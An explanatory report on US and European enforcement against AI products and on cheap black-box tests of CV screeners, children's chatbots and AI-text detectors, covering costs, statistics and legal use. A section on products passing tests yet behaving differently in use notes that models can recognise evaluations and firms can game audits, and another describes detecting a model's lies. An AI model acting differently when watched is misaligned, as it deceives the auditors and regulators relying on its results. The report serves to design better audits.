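The FTC has kept bringing cases over false claims about AI. It announced its case against Workado in April 2025, under Ferguson, as Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* reported, and made the order final that August, a month after the Action Plan. When it cancelled the Rytr order, it promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*. The three "Active Listening" cases followed in May 2026. The Rytr order appears to be the only AI order the review has overturned so far.

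The timing is even stronger evidence that unwillingness alone doesn't explain the lack of enforcement. Before 2025, the FTC's leaders wanted to take on harmful algorithms, and one commissioner had argued as early as 2020 for using Section 5 against discriminatory ones. The EEOC's chair was worried about hiring software. Yet neither agency brought more than two cases about what an AI product did. European regulators, who don't answer to the White House, haven't brought many such cases either. Something else was holding enforcement back, plausibly the difficulty of finding and proving violations.

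The executive orders don't bind the states. Massachusetts reached its disparate-impact settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025, less than three months after President Trump told federal agencies to turn away from such cases. EPIC reports that more than half the states have passed an AI law and that state legislators introduced around 1,400 AI bills in the first half of 2026. But most bills fail, and the ones that pass add duties without necessarily adding investigators. Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which may make some states more cautious.

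### What agencies do with free evidence

From outside, it is hard to tell whether an agency can't find violations or doesn't want to pursue them, because either way it brings few cases. One way to find out is to give the agency good evidence for free and see whether it acts. The evidence would need to name the company, show the violation and include enough detail for the agency to repeat the test. The agency would also need to have a remedy for the violation, since otherwise its inaction might only reflect the limits of its powers.

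Even then, the agency might lack the lawyers to use the evidence. Comparing two kinds of violation would help with that. Suppose researchers give the FTC 20 files on AI products with false accuracy claims and 20 on chatbots that give children dangerous advice without any false claim by the maker. All 40 would take about the same amount of work to finish. If the FTC acts on eight of the first 20 and none of the others, a lack of staff can't easily explain the difference. If it acts on one and none, staff shortages remain a good explanation. (There's little point in including disparate impact, since the FTC has already announced that it won't act.)

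The researchers would also have to wait, perhaps for a year or more, and ask what had happened to each file, because an agency might have opened a confidential investigation or persuaded a company to fix its product without a public case. Sending the same files to several state attorneys general would show whether the evidence was good enough for another enforcer to use.

New York City has already provided a rough version of this experiment. The State Comptroller's auditors gave the city's regulator their list of potential violations for free, and the regulator declined to investigate them fully. Nobody in Washington had told it to leave employers alone. The reason it gave was limited resources. It now has more money and staff, so that explanation will be much less convincing if it still doesn't investigate.

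## How does a low-cost test of an AI product work, and what does it cost?

Even when an agency gets evidence for free, someone else has paid to produce it. When testing an AI product, most of the cost is people's time. Running 780 CVs through a current language model costs between $6 and $25, but designing the test and analysing the results takes days of work. Quirks in a careless test can look like bias in the product. A firm that knows it is being tested can also pass and then treat its customers differently from the testers.

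The DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, a paper from a forum of four UK regulators, distinguishes between checking a firm's documents, testing a system's outputs and inspecting its inner workings. The first three tests described here all examine outputs, so they need only black-box access, which means the tester can send inputs to the product and see the outputs.

### A paired test of a CV screener

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a CV screener treats women worse than men. She writes a CV, makes a copy and changes only the name, so that one is from James and the other from Emily. She submits both for the same job and records whether the screener passes each one, then does the same with many other CVs and jobs. Within each pair only the name differs, so a consistent gap must come from the names. (Names can also suggest age or class, so she needs several for each sex.)

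In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a test like this on fourteen language models. They took about 6,000 real US job advertisements and created four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

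The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. Those pairs reveal nothing about bias. In the other 1,396, it favoured the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired data, compares the two numbers:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If the model had no preference, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 is very strong evidence of bias. But the gap in interview rates was only 2.12 percentage points. If the model had passed half of the White applicants, the impact ratio would have been about 0.96, well above the 0.80 threshold.

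Some of the newer models showed no clear gap between Black and White names, and the rest favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points. Most of them also favoured women, while GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men. A tester therefore has to look for bias in both directions and repeat the test when the model changes. These results also don't describe any commercial screener, because its developer would add its own instructions and settings.

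*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) warns that the wording of those instructions can affect the answers. If the tester shows a model two CVs side by side, it may also favor the first. The paper cites an audit in which ties and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects it was meant to measure. Gao and colleagues avoided the order problem by submitting one CV at a time, but they used only one set of instructions.

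A paired test of names won't reveal the effect of a rule against career gaps, because James's and Emily's CVs have the same gaps. To find disparate impact, the tester needs men's and women's CVs that differ in the ways real applicants' CVs do. She also has to decide whether to test the software alone or the whole hiring process. New York's audit rules leave that choice open, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024).

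### How many CVs the test needs

Say a screener really does pass 50% of men and 40% of women. A test with ten CVs from each group could easily show five men and five women passing. Testers usually choose a sample large enough to give them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (5% significance). The number of independent applications needed in each group is roughly

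(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. A slightly more exact formula gives about 390, or 780 applications in total.

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If a CV and job advertisement together take up 1,500 tokens and the model uses 500 to reason and answer, the test needs about 1.2 million tokens of input and 0.4 million of output. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to its *Flagship models* price list, so the test costs about $6. It costs $25 with GPT-6.2 Astra and, at the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, about $12 with Claude Opus 5.5. To examine a finished screening product, a tester would also have to pay its developer for an account.

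Matched pairs can reduce the number of CVs needed, because differences between candidates no longer add noise to the result. If only the man passes in 12% of pairs and only the woman passes in 2%, which gives the same 10-point gap, about 110 pairs are enough. But a gap as small as GPT-3.5-turbo's would take about 1,000 pairs to detect with the same reliability.

Cheap tests also produce more false alarms because people run more of them. An agency that tests 100 fair screeners at 5% significance will wrongly flag about five. It can retest those five with new CVs before accusing anyone. When Gao and colleagues applied a stricter threshold to account for the number of models, two of their race results no longer met it.

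Showing that a screener favours men is much easier than showing that its impact ratio is below 0.80. In the example above, the true ratio is exactly 0.80, so no amount of data could show that it is lower. If the true ratio is slightly lower, halving its distance from 0.80 roughly quadruples the number of CVs needed. The table assumes that the screener passes 50% of men, with the same significance, power and price per CV as the $6 test.

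| True impact ratio | Women who pass | CVs needed per group | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 30% | 300 | $5 |
| 0.70 | 35% | 1,200 | $20 |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 5,000 | $80 |
| 0.78 | 39% | 31,000 | $500 |
| 0.79 | 39.5% | 125,000 | $2,000 |

Even the last row is affordable, but the tester would need 250,000 realistic, meaningfully different CVs. Submitting the same CV a thousand times mostly shows how the screener treats that CV. An employer with 2,000 applicants has a similar problem, because it has too few records to reliably distinguish a ratio of 0.78 from one of 0.80.

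*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that an auditor can calculate an impact ratio without knowing which applicants would do the job well. A good ratio therefore doesn't show that a screener judges applicants well, since one that chose people at random would also have a ratio close to 1.

### Scripted children talking to a chatbot

Testing how a chatbot treats children is harder because the tester can't just count yeses and noes. A typical test works like this:

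1. Experts write a scenario, including the child's age and situation, the opening message and what a safe reply should contain.
2. One language model plays the child and holds a conversation with the chatbot.
3. A second model, the grader, reads the conversation and marks the replies against a list of criteria.
4. People check a sample of the grader's marks.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots with this method, using simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about subjects such as self-harm, medication and emotional dependence on the chatbot. The researchers turned these into 983 versions by varying the teenager's behaviour, for example whether the teenager agreed or refused to tell a parent. The conversations lasted up to 20 exchanges, and the grader marked them against 22 criteria.

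The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time without special instructions, and 24.9% of the time when the researchers told them that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. The researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so these rates are not the share of replies that were unsafe.

Chatbots often failed only when the teenager persisted. Without the special instructions, they failed the mental-health diagnosis criterion 11.8 percentage points more often when the teenager pushed back after a refusal than when the teenager accepted it. A test that ended at the first refusal would have missed these failures.

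Results also depend on what information the chatbot has about the user. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested thirteen models with questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. When nothing suggested that the user was a child, no model averaged more than 3.31. When the instructions gave the child's age, every model scored above 3.8. The maker of a talking toy can include the age in its instructions, but a general chatbot may have no indication that the user is a child.

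It's best to test the product that children actually use. Mock and colleagues tested the models through developer interfaces, so their results don't directly describe consumer apps, which may have extra filters or age checks. Testing a toy takes longer because a person or a recording has to speak to it in real time. At that pace, 200 ten-minute conversations would take about 33 hours.

A text conversation with 20 exchanges, replies of about 150 words and 22 separate gradings costs roughly 50 cents at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, or somewhat more if the models reason at length. Two hundred such conversations would cost about $100.

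### How far to trust the grader

Before using their grader, Mock and colleagues compared it with ten clinicians. Three clinicians independently reviewed each of 30 conversations. The grader agreed with the majority on 91% of the items, but most of those items only concerned whether a criterion applied. On the 58 items where a criterion did apply and someone had to judge the reply, agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

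Comparing graders with each other is cheaper but less informative. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), three models from different companies gave the same verdict on 85.3% of replies in a child-safety test, but they could still have made the same mistakes. Arif and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro as their grader, partly for its consistency and low cost, and it gave lower average scores than the other models they considered. A strict grader helps find possible problems, but its raw failure rate could be unfair to the company.

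Even a fairly accurate grader can be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are unsafe, and the grader flags 90% of the unsafe replies and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 45 unsafe replies and 95 safe ones, so only about a third of its flags will be correct. But people can then read 140 replies instead of 1,000, which takes about 23 hours at ten minutes each, and they will end up with 45 confirmed examples. They will miss the other five unless they also check replies that the grader passed.

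### Checking an advertised accuracy figure

Checking an accuracy claim is usually the simplest test. The tester collects examples with known answers, runs them through the product and counts the mistakes. For a detector of AI-written text, she can generate the AI texts and collect human texts written before chatbots became common.

A tester needs very few examples to disprove an accuracy claim that is far too high. A detector that is right 98% of the time would almost never make nine mistakes in 20 texts, but one that is right 53% of the time, like Workado's on non-academic text, would make about that many. Smaller exaggerations take more texts to prove. If the true accuracy is 95%, the tester needs about 300 texts to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 98%. If the true accuracy is 97%, she needs about 1,800.

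Choosing the right texts is harder than counting the mistakes. Suppose a detector is 98% accurate on academic writing and 53% accurate on marketing copy. Its overall score will be 93.5% if the test is 90% academic writing and 10% marketing copy, but 75.5% if the test is half of each. The tester should choose texts that match the claim, which means a wide mixture if the claim covers all types of text. She also needs a sensible balance of human and AI texts, because a useless detector that labels everything as AI will score 90% if 90% of the texts come from AI.

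Some claims are expensive to check because the mistakes are rare and only an expert can spot them. Pieces Technologies advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one per 100,000 for its summaries of patients' notes. If that is a rate per summary, the chance of finding two or more severe errors in 10,000 summaries would be less than one in 200, so finding two would be strong evidence against the claim. But a clinician who spent five minutes on each summary would need more than 800 hours to check 10,000. To confirm the claim with 95% confidence, a tester would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

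### What the three tests cost

The costs in the table include both queries and labour. The hours of labour are rough assumptions, priced at $150 an hour for clinicians and $100 for everyone else. The CV test uses 780 applications, the chatbot test 200 text conversations and the detector test 300 texts.

| Cost | CV screener | Chatbot | Text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries or subscription | $6 | $100 | $50 |
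| Writing or collecting the test material | $4,000 | $12,000 | $1,500 |
| Checking the grader | None | $6,750 | None |
| Analysing and writing up the results | $2,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| **First product** | **$6,006** | **$22,850** | **$2,550** |
| **Each further product** | **$2,006** | **$4,100** | **$1,050** |

The cost of checking the grader assumes that three clinicians review each of 30 conversations, as in Mock and colleagues' study, and that each review takes half an hour.

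These tests are cheap mainly when the tester can reuse the same material on many products. Testing one chatbot costs nearly $23,000, but if the same team tests 100, each test costs about $4,300 on average. This saving is the best argument for a standard test. Cheaper AI wouldn't change the totals much unless it also took over the design and analysis.

### What more access would add

AI firms often refuse to let auditors look inside their models, citing trade secrets and privacy. To see how much this matters, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* In each, they varied how much of the model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many of its answers the auditor had, and how much computing power was available to analyse them.

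| What the auditor was trying to do | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | More data and computing power |
| Tell whether a firm had swapped the model's answer for its answer to a different question | Access to the model's inner workings |
| Tell whether a language model's reply was a lie | Access to one of the model's internal layers |

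In the fairness audit, the researchers built 1,650 small models with different amounts of bias. Given enough computing power, more queries cut the average error in the auditor's estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while looking inside the models cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough outputs.

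The audit for swapped answers gave the opposite result. An auditor who saw only each model's final yes or no did no better than chance, however much data or computing power was available. The swapped answers were real answers the model had given to other questions, so nothing about them looked wrong. Seeing the model's internal calculations raised the auditor's average score from 0.5 (chance) to roughly 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

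In the lie-detection audit, more replies and access to the model's internals could partly substitute for each other. On the same scale, an auditor with 3,000 replies and no internal access scored 0.90, while one with only 100 replies but access to one internal layer scored 0.92. With both 3,000 replies and that access, the score was 0.98. But even with full access and the most data, the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from their training data.

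The exact numbers probably won't carry over to commercial products. The first two audits used tiny models with five inputs each, and the researchers could train their auditing methods on models whose true behaviour they already knew. But the basic contrast makes sense, because an outsider can measure bias in a CV screener without seeing its code, as long as the firm hasn't interfered with the answers.

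### Passing the test and behaving differently in use

A firm can only give testers special treatment if it can tell them apart from customers. This is easy if testers announce themselves or use a special account, and not much harder if they send 780 nearly identical CVs in an hour. The firm could then direct their queries to a more careful version of its product, much as Volkswagen made cars that ran cleaner during emissions tests.

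A firm might also use less blatant methods, such as training its chatbot on published test questions, submitting a safer configuration than most customers use, or releasing a worse update after passing the test. A language model may also behave differently when a conversation looks artificial, even if nobody at the firm intended it to. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that models can often recognise an evaluation.

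Testers can make all this harder by not announcing themselves. They can buy the product through an ordinary account, spread their queries over several weeks and vary the wording. They can also run the test twice, once openly and once in secret. If a chatbot gives 8 unsafe replies out of 400 in the announced test and 40 out of 400 in the secret one, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The result would justify demanding the firm's records, though it wouldn't prove that the firm cheated, because the two sets of conversations might differ in some other way.

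Repeating the test every month gives testers a regular chance to catch harmful updates. Using more conversations in each test helps them catch occasional problems. If a chatbot misbehaves in 5% of conversations, a test with 20 conversations has a 64% chance of including at least one bad one, and a test with 60 has a 95% chance.

Testing a CV screener in secret is harder, because its developer knows which employers are its customers. Secrecy also makes results harder to verify, because the firm can't check whether a test was fair without seeing the questions. But once the questions are published, the firm can train its product to pass. Testers could publish old questions and write new ones for each round, though this makes every round more expensive.

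### Tools that read documents instead of testing products

Many services that claim to check whether an AI product complies with the law never test the product. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve such tools, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Eight were questionnaires and two were chat assistants. Of the other two, one compared a model's documentation with the law's requirements, and one scored models using the results of technical tests.

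Most tools were better at identifying which rules might apply to a firm than at checking whether the firm followed them. Ten of the twelve covered the Act's bans and its definition of high-risk systems. Only four or five covered each duty on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The researchers also ran six invented cases, including a CV screener, through the eight questionnaires. On average, 65% of the sentences in the resulting reports contained hedging words such as "may". One chat assistant changed its verdict from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected.

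A developer could answer every question honestly, receive a reassuring report and never learn that its screener passes 50% of men and 40% of women. Tao and colleagues warn that such tools may give firms a false sense of compliance.

Language models are already fairly good at judging legal compliance from documentation. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) created 120 extracts from the documentation of fictional AI systems. Three people with legal training rated each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with a particular article of the EU AI Act. The best of the ten models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. The worst, o3 mini, was more lenient than the humans on 54% of them. All ten models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

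The human raters didn't always agree, though. One extract about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. A model can't match the right answer more closely than the experts can define it. It can also assess only what the firm has written down. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, warn that if the firm leaves out a relevant fact, an automated check may wrongly report its system as compliant.

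Document checks could still help agencies when the law regulates the document itself. New York's regulator missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found in 32 companies' hiring audits. A language model could plausibly have flagged a missing date or an impact ratio that didn't match the selection rates, leaving staff to examine the harder questions.

### What firms pay for a full audit

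Published prices for full audits vary widely, partly because sellers use "audit" to mean very different things. Langley (2026) says in *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* that an independent audit of one hiring tool in New York starts at about $1,500 to $2,000, while large firms often charge tens of thousands of dollars for complicated jobs. Langley's company sells audits for $1,950, so he has a reason to present the low figure as normal. Another vendor, SOMA, charges $9,000.

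AI Audits EU offers to classify a system under the EU AI Act and list its compliance gaps for €4,000 and up (*Start with a readiness assessment*). AIReg-Bench cites an estimate of €7,500 for a compliance assessment of one system. Marino and Lane cite a figure of up to €400,000 for some types of system, but that is for complying with the Act, which includes fixing any problems an assessment finds.

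New York's audits can be cheap because the law requires little more than calculating selection rates and impact ratios, often from data that the employer or vendor already has. The auditor doesn't have to write hundreds of CVs or check whether the tool behaves differently when it isn't being audited. Most of the fee presumably pays for the auditor's independence and signature.

At these prices, cost is probably not the main reason so few New York employers post an audit. Two days of maximum fines for using an unaudited tool would total $2,000, slightly more than Langley's company charges for a year.

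## Can test results support a legal case, and have they done so?

Testing a text detector might cost $2,550, but the result alone isn't enough for a legal case. An agency or private claimant must prove every fact the law requires, called its elements, and a test usually establishes only some of them. Test results are most useful when they contradict a seller's advertising. The FTC relied on such results against Workado and IntelliVision, and both times other people had already published the tests. Tests showing that AI toys give children dangerous advice led shops to remove the toys within weeks, but no federal case is known to have followed.

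### What the claimant has to prove

Test results are most useful in cases about false performance claims. If a company advertises its product as "98% accurate", the meaning is fairly clear, and the FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers. The agency still has to show that the claim was false or unsupported, and a sound test can provide most of that evidence.

Tests are much less useful against vague boasts. Workado also called its detector "one of the most trusted", but the single count in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) covers only the 98% figure. Fleischaker reports that the advertising industry's self-regulator, the National Advertising Division, keeps finding AI productivity claims that rest on users' impressions instead of measurements. If testing became cheap, some sellers would probably drop their numbers and write "highly accurate" instead.

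Disparate impact is harder to prove with a test, because the invented CVs in a $6 test aren't real applicants. The claimant has to show that a particular practice disadvantages the people who compete for the job. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court said the comparison should generally be among people qualified for the job.

The choice of comparison group can determine whether a test shows a disparity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to drive lorries, and 800 of the men and 500 of the women have the right licence. A screener passes half of the licensed applicants of each sex, or 400 men and 250 women. Among all applicants, 25% of women and 40% of men pass, so the impact ratio is about 0.63. Among licensed applicants, the ratio is 1. The low ratio comes entirely from the licence requirement, which the employer could easily justify.

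The employer can also defend a real disparity by showing that the screener's scores are job-related. An impact ratio doesn't measure this, so someone has to compare the scores with how well people did after being hired. But a tester who can change the screener's settings can help with the last step of a disparate-impact case, in which the worker points to an alternative with less impact. If switching off a rule against career gaps raises the ratio from 0.70 to 0.92, and the scores predict performance just as well, the employer will struggle to explain why it kept the rule.

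A paired test rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation, but it leaves open whether the employer intended to discriminate. An employer accused of disparate treatment might reply that it didn't know its software reacted to women's names and didn't want it to, and courts haven't clearly settled whether that is a defence.

In a typical US lawsuit over a badly designed product, the plaintiff must show that the product was dangerous in foreseeable use and that the danger caused her injury. Many states also require her to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Test results can be good evidence of such a design. The chatbots in the SAFE-Teen study failed much less often when the researchers added safety instructions. A plaintiff could argue that adding those instructions was a safer design that cost almost nothing. The company might answer that the instructions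 made the chatbot less helpful, so testers should measure helpfulness too.

In federal court, the judge also decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough to use. Judges consider whether others can repeat the method, how often it gives wrong answers, whether it follows recognised standards and whether experts accept it. A standard test that many people have run on many products should do better on each of these criteria than one designed for a single lawsuit.

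### How companies can challenge a test

A company can object that the tester examined the wrong product or version. Thomson Reuters did so in 2024, after Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested its Practical Law assistant for *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI legal research tools. The company argued that they should have tested its Westlaw tool. The researchers then tested that tool, which hallucinated in about 33% of its answers, compared with 17% for the Practical Law assistant. Testers can avoid most of these disputes by recording the product's name, version and date, and by showing the company the results before publishing them. In a deception case, the test must also match the period when the advertisement ran.

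OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that the AI teddy bear Kumma discussed sexual matters in depth when researchers prompted it. Toy makers can object that no child talks like the researchers. Testers can prepare for this objection by writing scripts in advance, based on what children really ask, and by reporting every conversation, including the harmless ones. They should also separate ordinary questions from deliberate provocation. If a toy fails in 4 of 100 ordinary conversations and 30 of 100 provoked ones, the 4 ordinary failures are better evidence of danger in normal use. The 30 provoked failures still matter, because it is foreseeable that some children will try to shock a toy.

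Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a company can dismiss one bad reply as a fluke. But if a company greatly overstates its product's accuracy, even a short test can show that the gap isn't due to chance. For rare failures, the tester needs to repeat the conversations and report a rate. Two failures in 200 conversations suggest a rate of about 1%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. If 10,000 children each have one such conversation a day, a 1% rate would mean about 100 failures a day.

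A model's developer can also blame the deployer's settings. When Bloomberg journalists reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 ranked CVs differently depending on the applicants' names, OpenAI replied that results from an unadjusted model may not reflect how its customers use it. That is a fair objection to using the test as evidence about a particular employer. A case against an employer or toy maker needs a test of the finished product, and a case against the developer also needs a test on the default settings.

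A developer may still be liable for what a deployer tells its customers. Fleischaker notes that the FTC has recently charged vendors that supplied other businesses with deceptive marketing materials. So if a vendor gives its resellers a false accuracy figure to advertise, a test that disproves the figure could support a case against both the vendor and the resellers.

### Workado: the evidence was already online

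The test in the Workado case cost the FTC nothing. Students in Norway had built the detection model for an undergraduate thesis and published it online with their test results. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado put the model into its own product unchanged, so the company couldn't claim that the students had tested something different.

Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' results for academic text, but it sold the detector mainly for checking marketing copy. On non-academic text, the best accuracy the students measured was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

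In its press release, the FTC called the second figure an "accuracy rate", but it is really a detection rate, because it leaves out the human-written texts. If both figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have been right about 95.8% of the human ones:

(53.2% + 95.8%) ÷ 2 = 74.5%

At trial, Workado could have argued that its detector was right about three-quarters of the time rather than half, but that would still have been far below 98.3%.

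The FTC could probably also have won on lack of substantiation alone. According to the complaint, the students' results were the only evidence Workado had, and they didn't support the figure for non-academic text.

The case was slow even though the evidence was free. The earliest copy of the advertising in the complaint dates from October 2023, and the FTC finalised its order 22 months later, in August 2025. Workado had removed the accuracy claims from its website in June 2024 and stopped offering its $49-a-month subscription that August. The FTC announced the case in April 2025, too late to protect people who had subscribed because of the claims.

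The order requires Workado to publish a description of its evidence within a day of making a new claim, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). It doesn't require the company to improve its detector. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* quotes the draft email to Workado's customers: "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." The company did not admit wrongdoing.

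### IntelliVision and the "zero bias" claim

IntelliVision sells facial recognition software that other companies build into products such as home security panels. From late 2018 to early 2024, it advertised the software as having "zero gender or racial bias". It also told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* (2024) uses a US government agency's test results against a company. The agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests facial recognition software and publishes the results. IntelliVision submitted its own algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Their error rates differed by people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision was also outside the top 100 for false non-matches, in which software fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person.

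The ranking plainly contradicts the accuracy claim. The bias claim is harder to judge because people disagree about how to measure bias. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, refused to define bias as unequal error rates. But he reasoned that because IntelliVision hadn't explained what it meant by the word, it had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation of its claim, including equal error rates.

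This approach makes a tester's job much easier, but it works only if the company has claimed "zero bias." The tester can then choose one reasonable meaning of that phrase and show that the product doesn't meet it, without proving that her definition is the best one.

NIST's tests also could not prove the whole case. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it advertised. An outsider can't tell from error rates how many people were in the training data, so an agency needs information from the company's records or staff.

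The FTC announced the case in December 2024, a year after the ranking it cited and about six years after the claims began. The order lasts 20 years. As Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) explains, IntelliVision must support future claims with reliable testing and keep records of the methods, results and images used. The order doesn't require the company to make the software more accurate or less biased.

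IntelliVision helped create the evidence against itself by entering a voluntary public test. If agencies mostly pursue companies that volunteer, others will have a reason not to enter such tests. Agencies can reduce that incentive by also pursuing companies that advertise high accuracy without any test results.

### Facebook's housing advertisements

In October 2016, journalists at ProPublica bought a housing-related ad on Facebook that excluded people Facebook had linked with Black, Asian or Hispanic identity. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and charged it with discrimination in March 2019.

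ProPublica had shown that advertisers could discriminate. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook's own system skewed audiences even when advertisers didn't ask it to. They spent under $10,000 on ads, all with the same target audience. The audience that saw their ads for lumber jobs was 90% male, while the audience that saw their ads for supermarket cashiers was 85% female. Facebook also skewed the delivery of their housing ads.

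To rule out users' reactions as the cause of the skew, the researchers made some images almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but Facebook's software could still classify the picture. The audiences remained skewed. This was good evidence that Facebook's automated predictions were at least partly responsible, and outsiders obtained it without seeing any code.

The study came out a few days after HUD's charge, so it can't have started the government's case. But it provided public evidence for one of HUD's main allegations, that the delivery system itself discriminated. The Justice Department sued and settled in June 2022, more than three years after the study and almost six years after ProPublica's first advertisement.

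This settlement changed how the product worked, which the FTC's two orders did not do. Meta, Facebook's parent company, built a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with the people who were eligible to see it, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity, and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the gap to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements by sex, and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity.

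Imana and colleagues (2025) tested the new system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The system reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw an advertisement for the same money. The settlement's terms allow this. If an advertisement would have reached 1,000 men and 600 women, Meta could equalise the numbers by reaching only 600 of each, which would leave no woman better off.

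Campaigners at Global Witness later ran test advertisements for jobs in Europe. Their complaint led to the Dutch ruling against Facebook in February 2025. This kind of evidence has now supported findings or settlements under two countries' laws.

### Talking toys

The consumer group PIRG tested four AI toys in 2025, according to Combs (2025). One of them, a bear called Kumma, told researchers where to find knives. Within days of PIRG's report on Kumma, OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, for violating its policies.

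PIRG tested seven toys the following year. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo had promised a "rigorous" review after the 2025 tests, but its plastic bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row. A panda made by GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

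PIRG's costs aren't public, but Kumma sells for $99 and the panda for $120. At around $100 each, seven toys would cost about $700, so most of the expense was presumably the researchers' time.

Shops acted much faster than any regulator. By 20 November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys that PIRG flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). By 2 December, roughly two weeks after the findings, Amazon was removing most children's AI chatbot toys (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). It also removed toys that NBC News identified in its own tests.

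Amazon faced other pressure besides the tests, as more than 150 organisations and experts had asked it to stop selling these toys and a California ban was about to start. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, lists Miko among the brands removed, even though Miko said that PIRG had found its safety guardrails the most consistent.

Miko also shows how much a test result depends on what the tester measures. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* rated the risk from Miko 3 and two other toys "unacceptable", partly because their design encouraged emotional attachment. A toy can refuse to discuss knives and still get that rating. A court would need to know which of these dangers the law covers.

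Test results probably haven't supported a case by the Consumer Product Safety Commission over an AI product, and probably can't. Its acting chairman, Feldman (2026), in *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, said that the agency "is not a content regulator" and that its authority covers only physical injury. The toy's physical characteristics or operation must also cause the injury. If a toy tells a child where the knives are and she cuts herself, its maker could argue that the knife caused the injury. Better tests wouldn't overcome that argument. Feldman also said that the agency had found no evidence of real injuries from AI in toys. Tests like PIRG's can only show a risk of injury.

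The FTC could use some of the same results more easily. Ropet claims that the "Minor Mode" on its robotic pet stops it from taking new photographs, but PIRG found that the pet still took them. If others can repeat the result, it contradicts what the company told buyers. As of early December, the FTC hadn't announced a case, but PIRG's report was less than three weeks old. In a letter the previous March, senators had urged the agency to act on unsupported claims about toys' educational benefits (Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026)).

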